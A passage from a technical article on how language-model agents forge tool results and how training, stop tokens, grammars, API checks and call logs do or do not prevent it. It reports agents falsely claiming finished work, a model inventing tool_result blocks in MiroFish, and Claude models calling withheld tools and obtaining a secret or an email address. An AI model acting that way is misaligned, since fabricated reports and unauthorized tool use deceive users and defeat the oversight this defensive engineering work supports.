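The agents also became better at their tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the guide's claim that the practice is ruinous. On the benchmark TerminalBench-2.0, Qwen3-8B solved 5.17% of tasks with the added loss and 2.70% without it. But the experiment is a weak test of forgery. The harness ran the first command the model wrote in each turn and returned the real output, so a habit of inventing output could do little harm. The added loss also seems to have covered only the output, not the marker that opens the message. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the loss's weight at 0.05. At 0.2, some runs ended up producing commands whose output was easy to predict but useless.

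Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents*, object to such training for a different reason. Most tokens in a web page or terminal log have no bearing on the agent's next decision, so most of the added loss trains the model to reproduce irrelevant text. They instead train the model to predict its next several actions, and report up to 1.9 times the sample efficiency of *ECHO* on ScienceWorld, a simulated environment. If the result holds up, developers have less reason to include tool output in the loss.

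### Penalties for what the model writes

Supervised fine-tuning lowers the marker's probability at every assistant position, even where the model was already unlikely to write it. A reinforcement learning penalty applies only when the model produces the penalized behavior. If a model writes a marker once in a million tokens, few training attempts will contain one, so the penalty will rarely apply. But if the model often continues past the end of a call, a penalty can reach the position there that supervised training did not train, because the model now generates those tokens itself.

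*MindWatcher* (MindGPT-ov Team, Li Auto, 2025) uses a penalty of this kind. Models in the team's experiments tended to write several tool calls in a row without waiting for results, which the team describes as effectively hallucinating the results. The team subtracts 0.2 for each call that received no response and multiplies the total by 0.05 before adding it to the reward. A run with five calls and one response therefore loses 0.04, while a correct answer earns 1. This small penalty can still matter because the method scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same question. When all of them are correct, a gap of 0.04 may decide which ones training favors.

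The penalty counts calls and responses but does not detect forged results. *MindWatcher* also penalizes any text outside the permitted tags, which would probably catch a forged result written between two calls. A result invented in the reasoning would escape both penalties, because reasoning has its own permitted tags and the invented result adds no call.

To penalize a forged result, the training software must also know that the model wrote it. Hugging Face describes a common training loop that encodes the finished conversation again and searches for role markers to find the assistant's text. If the model had written a complete tool message, this search would attribute the message to the tool and mask it, so the penalty would miss the forged tokens. Hugging Face recommends another method, mainly because encoding text a second time can produce different token numbers. In this method, the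 software adds each piece to a running list of tokens as it arrives and records whether it came from the model or a tool. A forged message would then be recorded as the model's.

### A small probability over a long run

Even a very improbable marker can appear if a model writes enough text. Assume that its probability is one in a million at every position, a figure chosen for illustration, and that an agent writes 100,000 tokens in a run. The chance of at least one marker is

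1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%.

The calculation wrongly treats all positions as equally risky. Suppose a run contains 50 calls, the serving software fails to stop after them, and the marker has a 1% chance of appearing after each one. The chance that it appears at least once in those 50 positions is about 39%. An estimate based on ordinary prose would miss this risk because it would never sample those positions. Many serving setups discard very improbable tokens before choosing the next one. This can remove the risk in the middle of a message, but not after a call if the marker is likely there.

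The positions are not independent either. Once a forged result is part of the conversation, the model may continue the pattern, so markers probably occur in clusters. At one in a million per position, the average is 0.1 markers per run. The average would be the same if one run in a thousand contained a hundred markers and the rest contained none.

### The same tag in ordinary tokens

Training lowers the probability of a single marker token, but a model can spell the same tag with other tokens. In the Qwen2.5 token numbers that Hugging Face prints, the opening tag of a tool result and the line break after it take four ordinary tokens, which appear to be an angle bracket, "tool", "_response", and a closing bracket joined to the line break. Each of these is a correct prediction somewhere in the model's own messages, such as in code or markup. Training therefore raises their probability in some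 contexts and lowers it in others, without making any of them improbable everywhere.

Training suppresses the later pieces of the tag even less than the first. During supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from the real text before it. Wherever an assistant message continues with something other than an angle bracket, training lowers the bracket's probability. But if no assistant message in the data contains the bracket followed by "tool", training has no position at which to lower the probability of "_response" after them. Once a model has written the first two pieces, it may well complete the tag, because it has read the whole sequence many times in real results.

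Training affects the content of a forged result even less. "London is 12°C" could be an invented tool result or a correct final answer, and fine-tuning on tool transcripts teaches the model to write such answers. In those transcripts, a tool has normally returned the figure. Unless some examples show the model admitting it has no data when a result is missing, training doesn't teach it what to write in that case. The same is true of "the search returned 12 hits", which is an ordinary, correct sentence after a search has run.

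## Stopping, banning and constraining tokens during generation

Training doesn't teach a model what to write directly after a tool call, so the serving software has to keep it from writing anything there. The software can do this because it picks each token, while the model only scores the candidates. For every token, the software repeats the same steps:

1. It runs the model on the sequence so far and gets a logit for each token in the vocabulary.
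2. It may change some of the logits, for example to rule out a token.
3. It converts the logits into probabilities and draws one token.
4. It compares that token, or the text that the token completes, with a list of stopping points.
5. If there is a match, it ends generation and returns the output. Otherwise it adds the token to the sequence and starts again.

Stop tokens and stop strings work at the fourth step, so they can only cut off what would come next. Bans and grammars work at the second step and can keep a token from appearing.

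### Stop tokens

The software ends generation when the model produces a stop token. OpenAI's guide to the Harmony format names two stop tokens: the return token (number 200002), which ends a final answer, and the call token (200012), which ends a tool call. The token that closes an ordinary message (200007) doesn't stop generation, because a model may write several messages in a row.

In the London weather query, a gpt-oss model closes the call's arguments with a brace and then writes token 200012. The software has that token on its stop list, so it ends generation and passes the call to the harness. The model cannot add anything after the call in that output, whether a forged tool message or a plain sentence about the weather.

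The software usually takes its list of stop tokens from a settings file published with the model. The file for gpt-oss-120b originally listed 200002 and 199999 but not 200012, so the model kept generating after its tool calls, as zhuexe noticed. *Configure `call` as an EOS token*, by dkundel-openai and Cuenca, added the missing number (EOS stands for "end of sequence"). *Adding missing `tool` token to generation_config.json for vLLM*, by hammadtime and Zloi, made the same correction for another model with the same token numbers.

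The error is easy to make because the setting is in more than one place. Forgather's *EOS Tokens and generate() Stopping Criteria* explains that, in Hugging Face's software, several files contain end-of-sequence information, but the check after each token uses the generation settings in force for that request. OpenVINO's *OpenAI API responses endpoint* describes a request option, off by default, that makes the server continue past the end-of-sequence token.

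Llama models can end a tool call with either an end-of-message token or an end-of-turn token. Meta describes the end-of-message token as a possible stopping point, where the model can signal to the software running it that a tool call is needed. According to Pharia Skill's *Source code for pharia_skill.llama3.message*, Llama ends calls with this token only if the system prompt contains the line "Environment: ipython", and otherwise uses the end-of-turn token. Software that stops only at the end-of-turn token will therefore work until a developer adds that line.

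Even a complete list of stop tokens works only if the model ends its tool call properly. If a gpt-oss model finished its reasoning, forged a whole tool message and then answered the user, generation would stop only at the return token that follows the answer.

vLLM's code for Harmony shows what might happen to such a message. One function drops every message whose author is not the assistant, since it assumes these come from real tools. The forged message would disappear, and the harness would receive only the answer based on it. Another function in the same file joins all messages except the last into the model's reasoning, without checking who wrote them. Neither function would present the forgery to the harness as a tool result, but neither would report it.

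### Several calls in one output

Harmony's call token ends generation, so each output can contain only one call. In a discussion on Hugging Face, a developer described asking gpt-oss-120b for the weather in San Francisco and Japan. The model planned two calls in its reasoning, but the response contained only the call for San Francisco. Another developer, hcnguyen, traced this to the correction that had made the call token (200012) a stop token. With the previous version of its files, the model had returned both calls.

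A third participant posted what the model wrote when nothing stopped it. The question was about the electrical resistance of a copper wire and an aluminum wire. After the call for copper, the model wrote the arguments for aluminum and a second call token, then began explaining how to calculate resistance, although no tool had run. As posted, the second call had no start token and no recipient, so the model had already stopped following the Harmony format. The post breaks off before any figure appears, so it isn't clear whether the model went on to invent one.

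Two developers who removed token 200012 from the list restored parallel calls, but their model then seemed to hallucinate. It often ran out of context on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool calls, which the developers attributed to endless calls or hallucination. One participant guessed that OpenAI had not trained the model to stop after a group of calls and had given up parallel calls to prevent invented text. Nobody from OpenAI confirmed this in the discussion, and none of the reports includes a count.

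A harness can still get both weather reports by running one call at a time. It returns the result for San Francisco, and the model then calls the tool for Japan. This takes an extra generation, but the model never has to keep writing after a call without its result.

Other formats allow several calls by stopping at the end of the turn instead. In an example from Qwen, a user asks for the temperature in San Francisco today and tomorrow, and Qwen3 writes both calls in one output. The software has to let the model continue after the first call because another may follow. The model could then write a tool_response tag and an invented temperature. vLLM supports parallel calls for Llama 4 but not for Llama 3.

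Parallel calls cause another problem when the second depends on the first call's result. Suppose a user wants the weather in the city where a customer lives. A model that writes the customer lookup and the weather call together has to guess the city. The harness runs both calls and records a genuine weather report, possibly for the wrong city. The guessed city appears only as an argument to the weather call, so a search for forged results would miss it.

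Developers can often turn off parallel calls. In Dynamo, a serving system from NVIDIA, doing so can change the grammar so that the output ends after the first call, which prevents the model from writing a second one regardless of its training.

### Stop strings and reasoning

A stop string is a sequence of characters, such as "Observation:", that the software searches for in the decoded text. The string may span several tokens, so software that streams text to the user has to hold back anything that might be its beginning. A Rust decoder documented on docs.rs keeps such text in a buffer called a "jail" until it has determined whether to release it.

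Unlike a stop token, a stop string catches the marker however the model splits it into tokens. But the match must be exact, so if the stop string is "Observation:", a model that writes "Observations:" or "Tool output:" can continue with an invented result. The string can also end a legitimate answer too early, for example when a user asks for a lab report with the heading "Observation:".

Reasoning makes such accidental matches more likely. Qwen advises against using templates based on stop words, such as ReAct, with reasoning models like Qwen3, because the model may write the stop word in its thoughts and cause unexpected behavior in tool calls. For example, the model might write in its thoughts that the format requires an action and then "Observation:". The software would end generation there, before the model had written the real call. If the parser also searched the thoughts, it might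 run a draft call it found there.

Ignoring the stop string during reasoning would avoid the interruption, but it would let the model write a complete observation, with an invented result, in its thoughts. Qwen instead recommends putting tags around each call, a format Qwen3's template already supports. The parser finds the call by its tags, and generation stops at the token that ends the turn. The model can mention a tag or spell out the end-of-turn marker in its reasoning without stopping generation, because only the reserved token stops it.

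### Banning a token

To ban a token, the software sets its logit to minus infinity before it computes the probabilities. Since e^(−∞) is 0, the token's probability becomes exactly 0, which training can never achieve. The remaining probabilities grow to fill the gap. If the banned token *b* had probability p_b, every other token *k* now has

p′_k = p_k / (1 − p_b).

Banning the result marker barely changes the probabilities of other tokens in the middle of an answer, where the marker might have a probability of one in a million. After a tool call, the effect can be large. Suppose the software fails to stop generation there, and the model gives the marker a probability of 0.90 and an opening angle bracket 0.02. Banning the marker raises the bracket's probability to 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.20. The bracket may be the start of the same tag spelled out in ordinary tokens, so the ban makes this imitation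 ten times as likely to begin. A ban therefore works best with a stop token, which ends generation as soon as the call is complete.

Banning a token works for Mistral's result marker but not for Harmony's start token, which the model needs to generate. Banning the ordinary tokens that make up a tag would be worse, because the model could no longer write an angle bracket in code.

Dynamo bans tokens to prevent tool calls, not tool results. When a developer forbids tool use in a request, the software can ban the tokens that start a call. Another version of NVIDIA's documentation describes excluding strings instead, so that the model cannot complete the syntax of a call. The model can still write the first pieces of an excluded string, which also occur in ordinary text, but the software blocks any token that would finish it.

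The same method could exclude the text of a result tag, which would block that exact tag however it was split into tokens. But the model could still write a similar tag, and the ban would also stop it from quoting the exact tag when explaining its own format.

### Constraining the format

A ban applies everywhere, whereas constrained decoding changes the list of permitted tokens at each position. The developer supplies a grammar, a set of rules for what may follow what. The software keeps track of where the output is in the grammar and works out the set A of tokens that could come next. It sets every other logit to minus infinity, so that

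- p′_k = p_k / (the sum of p_j over all *j* in A) if *k* is in A
- p′_k = 0 otherwise.

For a weather tool with a single text field, `location`, the grammar first permits only an opening brace, then only tokens that spell the field's name, then a colon and a quotation mark. The city name is free text. After the closing quotation mark, the grammar permits only spaces and the closing brace.

Describing the format in the prompt is much weaker than enforcing it during sampling. OpenAI warns that a schema in the prompt will only influence the model, and that developers who want a guarantee must build a grammar and constrain sampling with it.

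In Harmony, a grammar could also constrain message headers by permitting only the word `assistant` after every start token. The model could still open its own messages and address calls to `functions.get_weather`, but it could no longer open a message as that tool. It could still write anything inside a message, because the grammar has to permit free text there.

The table shows which forged results each measure blocks when it works as intended.

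| Measure | Complete tool message | Result tag in ordinary tokens | Prose claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop token at the end of a call | Blocked after that call only | Blocked after that call only | Blocked after that call only |
| Stop string | Blocked if the string appears in the decoded text | Blocked if it matches exactly | Possible |
| Ban on a reserved result marker | Blocked | Possible | Possible |
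| Grammar for message headers | Blocked | Possible | Possible |
| Schema for a call's arguments | Possible | Possible | Possible |

No grammar could block the prose claim without also blocking honest reports, which can consist of exactly the same tokens.

Whether constrained decoding runs depends on the request. vLLM uses it when the developer names a function or requires a call. Under the setting "auto", which lets the model decide whether to call a tool, vLLM uses it only if at least one tool sets `strict: true`. Otherwise the model writes freely and the parser looks for calls in the text. NVIDIA says some parsers in Dynamo do not support these constraints.

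The `required` setting can also work differently on different servers. vLLM enforces it with a grammar, so the model has to write a call. In the forum thread *Gpt-oss-120b ignoring tools*, a representative of the hosting company Groq said that it can't force a call. For most models, Groq's server returns an error if the required call is missing. A bug prevented this error for the gpt-oss models, so a developer who had set `required` could receive an answer with no call and no warning.

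Forcing a call doesn't make its contents correct. According to its documentation, vLLM guarantees "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one." If the schema requires a city and the user hasn't named one, a strict grammar prevents the model from omitting it, so the model has to make one up.

### Invented argument fields

*Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) describes a fault that a schema can prevent. The coding agent Pi has a file-editing tool that takes two fields for each edit, `oldText` and `newText`. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added others, such as `requireUnique`, `matchCase` or `oldText2`. In the calls Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were correct to the byte, but Pi rejected the calls because of the extra fields and prompted the model to retry.

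Older Claude models didn't show the fault, and neither did the OpenAI Codex models that Ronacher tested. A simple request to edit a file didn't reproduce it, and it appeared only in some longer sessions. When Ronacher continued one user's session, about 20% of Opus 4.8's calls failed. Removing the earlier reasoning from the history halved the failure rate, and Anthropic's strict mode eliminated the failures in these runs.

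Ronacher suspects that the cause is training in a harness that tolerated malformed calls. The minified code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, repairs malformed calls and silently removes unknown fields. If Anthropic trained the models in a similar harness, a call with an extra field would still have succeeded and been rewarded. This would explain why the newer models are worse, but it remains a hypothesis because Anthropic's training environments are not public.

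The extra fields appeared after a long `newText` string, where the model chooses between a closing brace and a comma that starts another field. With a strict schema, constrained decoding can block the comma. Ronacher infers from the results that Anthropic's servers do something like this.

A schema constrains the names and types of fields, but not whether their values are true. `newText` can contain any string, including the code comment "all tests passed" when no test has run. The schema also doesn't constrain what the model writes after the call ends. Strict mode would have prevented Pi's rejected calls, but not a forged result in the answer.

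Claude Code doesn't use strict mode, presumably because Anthropic limits the complexity of the tool definitions. It does check the model's visible text for leaked call markup and asks the model to try again if it finds any. This catches a different failure, where the model writes a call but the software doesn't recognize it.

### Calls that the parser misses

After generation ends, a parser has to find the tool call in the output, which works only if the template, the model and the parser all follow the same format. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a case where they did not. An engineer ran Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 on vLLM 0.11.0 and gave it the 4,000 requests from Moonshot's test for hosting companies. Moonshot's API had produced 1,286 valid tool calls and no invalid ones. The vLLM setup produced 218 valid calls and 30 invalid ones, and 3,705 requests ended as ordinary answers, about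 1,000 more than on Moonshot's API.

The engineer found three causes:

- **No opening for the assistant's message.** For security, vLLM passes a template only the options that it explicitly declares. Kimi's template accepted the option that adds the assistant's header without declaring it, so vLLM dropped the option and the prompt ended after the user's message. The model continued the conversation in plain text.
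- **A converted empty message.** When an earlier tool call came with no other text, vLLM turned the empty string into a list. Kimi's template expected a string and wrote the list's programming notation into the prompt.
- **A strict parser.** Kimi's call identifiers should look like `functions.search:2`. The model sometimes wrote `search:2`, apparently because the history contained identifiers in that style from another system. The parser split the identifier at the period, found none, and discarded an otherwise valid call.

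After Moonshot corrected the template, valid calls rose to 1,007 according to the results table, or 971 according to the text. The table still lists 318 of 1,325 calls as invalid. The engineer found that the model sometimes called tools, such as an image generator, that appeared in the history but not in the current request. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which uses constrained decoding to permit only the tools in the request. vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

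The same table reports an overall success rate of 99.925%, because 3,997 of the 4,000 requests finished. The original setup also finished 3,997 requests, so a developer who monitored only completed requests would not have noticed that most tool calls were missing.

gpt-oss-120b had a less regular failure. In *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a thread on LangChain's forum, a developer named adam describes an agent that searched a software manual. Asked what had changed since version 8.0, the model looked up the release notes for one version after another. The first calls worked. On questions that needed about five calls or more, the model would at some point write a call that came back to the agent as raw Harmony text. The agent found no call in the expected field, took the text for the final answer and ended the run.

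adam's explanation is that the model wrote the call on the `analysis` channel, which is for reasoning and OpenAI's built-in tools, instead of on `commentary`. The raw call in the post does name the `analysis` channel. vLLM's code treats a similar call differently but also loses it. It classifies any message on that channel as reasoning, even one addressed to a developer's function, with an exception for the browser tool. If the Harmony parser cannot make sense of the end of the output, vLLM logs a warning and returns the raw text on the channel for final answers.

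The developers in the thread disagreed about whether the model or LangChain was at fault. Both seem to have contributed, since the model departed from its usual format and the software couldn't handle it. A workaround by adam searches the answer for anything that looks like a Harmony call and runs it. This recovers the missed calls, but it would also run a call that the model had only quoted from a document.

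Short tests are unlikely to find such a fault. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* says hosting companies should expect no invalid requests and a score above 90% on its function-calling test, whether one success in several attempts is enough or every attempt must succeed. OpenAI calls the test a smoke test and does not claim it guarantees accuracy. An implementation with an error that appears only after five calls could easily pass it.

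Missed tool calls also occur with other models. In *Keeps emitting `tool_call` json into the context*, theliphant reports that after a template update, Qwen3.6-27B began to stop at random and leave its tool calls as text. In *Qwen model speaking tool call JSON out loud instead of executing*, a developer describes a voice agent based on Qwen3-32B that read a tool call aloud to the caller instead of using the tool to end the phone call.

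When the harness misses a tool call, it stores the call as an ordinary assistant message and no tool runs. If the user then asks, "So what's the temperature?", the model's context contains its weather request but no result, followed by a question that assumes there is one. The model can call the tool again or explain that it has no data, but it can also invent a temperature, as models sometimes do after a user cancels a call. An API that requires a result for every call will not catch the problem, because it has no record of a call.

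None of these reports shows how often a missed call leads to a forged result. Cyleux's experience with Command R suggests one way it could happen. The model stopped calling tools after a few exchanges when the history contained no tool results.

Qwen warns that a model may not always follow the format, and tells developers to be ready to parse malformed calls themselves. When a harness finds call markup that it can't parse, it can return an error to the model as the tool's result. The model then reads that the call failed, where it might otherwise have invented a result.

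## What a function-calling API guarantees

When the parser recognizes a call, the API delivers it to the harness as data, separate from the model's prose. In an example from Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the response is a list of two blocks. A `text` block holds a sentence announcing a check of the weather in San Francisco, and a `tool_use` block holds the function's name, its arguments and an identifier for the call. The harness runs the function and returns a `tool_result` block with the same identifier and the content "15 degrees". If the function fails, the harness can send the error message instead and set `is_error` to true.

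OpenAI's Responses API works the same way with different names. A `function_call` and its `function_call_output` share a `call_id`, and OpenAI leaves the format of the output to the developer.

Identifiers matter most when a model calls the same function twice. In an example from Google's *Thought signatures*, a guide for Gemini developers, a user asks about the weather in Paris and London. The two results, 15C and 12C, include the function's name but no identifier or city, so only their order shows which temperature belongs to which city. If a harness returned them in the wrong order, the model would receive genuine results matched to the wrong cities. Google repeats the example in a second request format that includes identifiers. Google's Interactions API also returns an identifier with every call, according to *Documentation bug*, a post on Google's developer forum, although an example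 in the API's documentation omits it.

### Mismatches that the APIs reject

The harness sends the history back with each request, and the APIs check parts of it. If a check fails, the API returns error 400, the standard web code for an invalid request.

| Mismatch | APIs that reject it |
|---|---|
| A call without a result | Anthropic; OpenAI, for ordinary calls |
| A result without a call | OpenAI |
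| Text before the results in the same message | Anthropic |
| A result between two parallel calls | Google, for Gemini 3 |
| A call without its thought signature | Google, for Gemini 3, in the current turn |
| Altered reasoning in the latest assistant message | Anthropic |

Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* covers both the missing result and the altered reasoning. For OpenAI, the evidence comes from developers on its forum. In *Need Help*, Iyer got the error "No tool output found for function call" after forgetting to return a result. In *Issue with New Responses API*, vijayvinayaraj2000 got the opposite error, apparently after sending a result without the call it answered.

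These checks establish that calls and results match, but not where a result came from. A reply in the second thread explains that developers can make up their own identifiers as long as the call and the result use the same one. The reply's sample code contains a call for the weather in Toledo, Ohio, with the identifier `call_xyz1234`, and a hard-coded result of 62°F and partly cloudy. The code never runs a weather function. The API accepted the request, and the model told the user that it was currently 62°F in Toledo.

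The thread dates from 2025, and the pairing rule may have become less strict since. OpenAI's current reference page, *Create a model response*, lists the `call_id` of a result as optional. It also describes messages with the assistant role as "presumed" to come from the model, so the role of an earlier message depends on what the harness sends.

Google's thought signatures come closest to a test of origin. Gemini attaches a signature, an encrypted representation of its reasoning, to the first call in each step, and the harness must return it unchanged. A developer presumably can't produce a valid signature by hand, but the tool's result doesn't have one. Google also documents a setting that skips the check, for histories that contain calls from another model. Google's *Thought Signatures*, another version of the guide, adds that the API doesn't check signatures from earlier turns.

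A call without a result isn't always a mistake. OpenAI's *Async tool calling* describes an option that lets the model continue working while the application runs the tool. The harness returns the result in a later request and matches it to the call by `call_id`. This is useful for slow lookups, but it means the model writes after making a call and before receiving its result, which ordinary stopping rules prevent. If the model gives London's temperature before the result arrives, it has made the temperature up, even if the real result later agrees. The harness can detect this only if its call record includes when each result arrived.

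### The guarantee and its conditions

If the harness creates result blocks only from the output of tools it has run, no text the model writes can become a result block in the message history.

The parser sorts the model's output into text, reasoning and calls, and only the harness creates results. In the London forgery, the line "Observation:" and the invented 12°C would end up in a text block. If the model wrote a complete tool message with genuine reserved tokens, the software might discard it or classify it as reasoning, as vLLM's code for Harmony does, but it would not create a result block.

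The guarantee depends on the parser attributing everything the model generates to the assistant, even text that contains role markers. A parser that misses a call does less damage here, because no tool runs and no result block appears.

The guarantee also covers only the message history, not the tokens the model reads, because a template can still turn a marker written as ordinary text into a reserved token.

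The harness must also supply real tool results. In *The unauthorized tool call problem*, an article published by the AI company Answer.AI, Czapla (2026) tested several models with a history written by hand. It contained a call to `add_msg`, which adds a message, with the text "hello", and a result with the status "ok", though no tool had run. Czapla then asked each model to add a second message, "world". Grok 4.1 Fast reported that it had successfully added "hello" and cited the status as confirmation. GPT-5.2 also reported the first message as added. Both models described their history accurately, and neither could have detected that the harness had made it up.

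Invented results have ordinary uses, such as testing. Google's sample code returns a fixed 30°C for London, with a comment that marks it as a mock response. A harness may also need to report that it refused a call. In one of Czapla's tests, the library answered a call to a forbidden tool with a result, under that tool's name, stating that the tool was not defined. The result was true and useful to the model, but it shows that a result block alone doesn't prove that a tool ran.

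The last condition is that nothing copies the model's text into a result field, but a tool can do this itself. OpenAI's guide to function calling includes a tool that executes any Python code, and its example is a request for the model to print "hello world". The result is genuine because the tool ran and returned that text, but the model chose the words. With the same tool, a model could print "London: 12°C" and receive text it made up as a tool result. A developer could still trace that text to the call's arguments, but this would be harder if the tool passed the question to a second model, or if the harness had a model shorten long results before storing them.

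### Tools that the provider runs

When the provider runs a tool such as web search, the response contains both the call and the result, so the developer doesn't send a result. Anthropic's *Server tools* describes a `server_tool_use` block for the call, with an identifier that starts with `srvtoolu_`. A result block such as `web_search_tool_result` follows in the same assistant turn and includes that identifier.

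A developer can therefore no longer assume that the model wrote everything in the response. The guarantee still holds if the provider creates these result blocks only from searches it ran, but the developer has to trust the provider on this. The documentation describes such a system. Google's *Web search*, which covers Claude models on Google's cloud, includes a commented example in which the server appends the search results and then starts a new round of generation. According to Anthropic, the call also streams in pieces, as generated text does, while the result arrives whole.

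Developers can't always read what the tool returned. In Google's example, the search result includes each page's title and address, but the excerpts the model read are encrypted. According to OpenAI's reference page, developers must use the `include` field to request file search results and the output of Python code. Without the search results, a developer can confirm that a search ran but can't compare the model's account with what the search found.

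A call and its result may also arrive in separate responses. If Claude calls a web search and one of the developer's own tools at the same time, Anthropic's API returns both calls without running the search. The harness runs the developer's tool and sends back the result. The API then runs the search and puts its result at the start of the next response. Software that checked each response separately would wrongly report an unanswered search in the first and a result without a call in the second. Anthropic says the missing result is the only sign of a waiting call, so the software has to match identifiers across the whole exchange.

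### What the guarantee leaves out

The API checks the types of the blocks but not whether their text is true, so it will store "London is 12°C" as a valid assistant message even if no tool ran.

Invented figures are harder to deal with in a model's reasoning than in its prose, because the developer may be unable to see or remove them. OpenAI tells developers to return the reasoning behind a tool call along with the tool's result. Google requires them to return the encrypted signature, and Anthropic's API rejects a request if the reasoning in the latest assistant message has changed. These rules help the model continue after a call, but they also preserve any figure it invented in its reasoning.

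Strict schemas don't prevent forged tool results, because they check a call's arguments and not its result. OpenAI's reference page includes an `output_schema` field, which describes the output a function should return. Even if a harness enforced it, the harness would check only the output's structure, so an invented temperature could pass as easily as a real one.

Valid arguments don't make a result relevant either. When Czapla gave GPT-5.2 the invented history, the only available tool was `read_url`, which fetches web pages. Czapla says OpenAI's models use constrained decoding, so the model couldn't write a call to `add_msg`. In one run it instead fetched example.com nine times. Every call was valid and every result was genuine, but none had anything to do with adding a message. The model reported this in its summary.

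### A call to a withheld tool

Czapla began these tests after an incident in solveit, a programming environment in which any Python function can become a tool if the user grants access. A Claude 4.5 model called the `add_msg` function with made-up arguments, although Czapla had not yet given it access. The function existed in the environment, so the harness ran it. The model replied "Message added as requested", and a new note appeared.

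Anthropic's API delivered a call to a tool that was not in the request, just as it would deliver any other call. The harness then ran the function, which the user had not authorized. The result and the model's report were both genuine, so a search for forged results would have found nothing wrong.

Czapla reproduced the problem with Claude Opus 4.6. The request offered only `read_url`, but the harness could also reach a harmless test function named `read_secret`. Czapla switched off the library's protection against calls to tools the request didn't offer. The system prompt stated that any tools the user imported would become available, and the user's first message contained an import line and said the model could use `read_secret`. The model first replied that it had the tool, then called it when the user asked. The API returned a normal `tool_use` block, and the harness ran the function.

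Claude had some reason to believe the user, and small changes to the prompt could make it refuse. Opus 4.6 refused the call when the first message ended with an exclamation mark, but made it again when Czapla kept the exclamation mark and changed the name of the imported module. Haiku 4.5 made it about half the time. Opus 4.6 also refused a plain request to use a hidden tool, and Czapla says that models almost always do. A developer could easily test a few prompts, see only refusals and conclude that the API was blocking the calls.

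The harness can prevent this by comparing the name in each call with the tools in the current request. OpenAI's sample code raises an error for unknown function names, but that is not enough, because in solveit `add_msg` was a known function that the user had withheld. Czapla suggests that providers blank out any name that is not on the request's tool list. Until they do, the harness has to do the check. With this check in place, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received an error instead of the secret, apologized, and named `read_url` as its only tool.

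The check matters most when developers withhold tools for security. They may deny private data to an agent that reads web pages, because a malicious page could contain instructions to leak it. If the harness runs any function the model names, this restriction works only if the model refuses to call the withheld tools. In another of Czapla's tests, a Claude Sonnet model with permission only to list GitHub issues called a different function and obtained Czapla's email address.

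### Checking an answer against the call record

A harness with a complete call record can compare it with what the model tells the user. One of Google's examples asks the model to check flight AA100 and, if it is delayed, book a taxi two hours before departure. The call record would have two entries:

1. `check_flight`, for AA100, returned the status "delayed" and a departure time of 12 PM.
2. `book_taxi`, for 10 AM, returned the status "success".

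Suppose the model then answers, "AA100 is delayed until 1 PM. I've booked a taxi for 10 AM and emailed you the confirmation." For each claim, a simple check looks for a successful run of a suitable tool with matching arguments.

| Claim | Call record | Outcome of the check |
|---|---|---|
| AA100 is delayed | `check_flight` returned "delayed" | Passes correctly |
| It leaves at 1 PM | `check_flight` returned 12 PM | Passes wrongly |
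| The taxi is booked for 10 AM | `book_taxi` ran for 10 AM and succeeded | Passes correctly |
| The model emailed the confirmation | No email tool ran | Caught |

The check catches the claim about the email because no call could support it, but it misses the wrong departure time because the model called the right tool for the right flight and then misreported the output.

Searching the results for each reported value would catch the wrong time, since "1 PM" appears nowhere in them. It would also flag "noon", which is correct, and "10 AM", which appears only in the arguments of the taxi call. It would pass "the taxi comes at 12 PM", because a result gives that time for the flight. Catching such errors without false alarms requires a person or another model to compare the answer's meaning with the record, and either can make mistakes.

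The comparison has to use the harness's own log rather than the message history. Grok's claim that it had added "hello" matches the history that Czapla wrote, which contains both the call and the "ok". A log that the harness writes only when it runs a tool would have no entry for that call. The developer has no independent log for provider-run tools, so the comparison has to use the blocks in the responses instead. The harness must keep all of these blocks, because Anthropic's API can pause a long series of searches, after ten rounds by default, and each continuation contains only what is new.

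## Tool results passed as plain text

An API can keep the model's text out of the result fields only if the harness uses those fields. Some harnesses put tool results into ordinary messages instead, even when the model has a native format for them. They may do this to shorten a long history or to move a conversation from one provider's model to another's.

For the London weather query, such a harness might send the user message "get_weather returned: London is sunny". The model can read this as easily as a native result, but the phrase "get_weather returned:" now marks the result, and the model can write every token in it. If it does, the wording doesn't distinguish the invented result from a genuine one.

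Each text result in the history also gives the model a pattern it can continue, as the examples in a ReAct prompt do. This influence is probably strongest when the text is in assistant messages, because the model is writing the next assistant message.

### Text markers in a compressed history

Coding agents can make dozens of tool calls for a single request, so their harnesses often replace older history with a summary (compaction). Avi Cavale, founder of the AI development platform Quarterback, describes one such agent in TechNewsWorld's *The Safety Feature That Taught an LLM to Lie*. In long sessions, the agent began reporting work it hadn't done. When a user asked it to close an issue, it replied, "Done — issue #377 is now closed," but it had called no tool and the issue was still open. In short or fresh sessions, the same model called the tools correctly.

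Cavale hypothesized that the summaries confused the model because they described finished work without evidence that any tool had run. The remedy was a text marker at the end of each summarized turn, listing the tools the agent had called. After many turns with these markers, the model began to write them in its own replies, still without calling any tools. The harness then summarized those replies too, so each false marker became another example for the model to copy.

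The false reports came before the markers, so the markers didn't cause the original failure, but they made later false reports look more convincing. As far as the account shows, the model hadn't learned anything permanent, since it worked normally in a fresh session. The account comes from one developer and doesn't name the model. It shows that a model can copy such markers, but not how often this happens or whether false reports became more common after the change.

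### Invented results in MiroFish

A bug report for MiroFish (2026) describes a more complete forgery. MiroFish writes reports from a knowledge graph (a database of entities and their relationships). It used Claude Opus 4.6 through Anthropic's API, but its report generator followed the ReAct scheme and apparently handled tool calls and results as text.

1. The model wrote a tool call and, in the same response, a `tool_result` block with invented data.
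2. The harness added the whole response to the history and ran the tool.
3. The harness added the real result, so the model read the invented result first and the real one after it.

The finished reports could contain invented people, quotations and statistics. According to the bug report, a reader could detect these only by checking them against the entities in the knowledge graph. The model may have copied the tag from earlier results in the prompt. It may also have learned the tag in training, since Anthropic uses the same name for its result blocks.

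MiroFish did run the tool, unlike the harness in the London forgery. A check that looked only for a matching call would therefore pass, so the developer would have to compare the invented data with what the tool returned.

### Missing results in Command R's history

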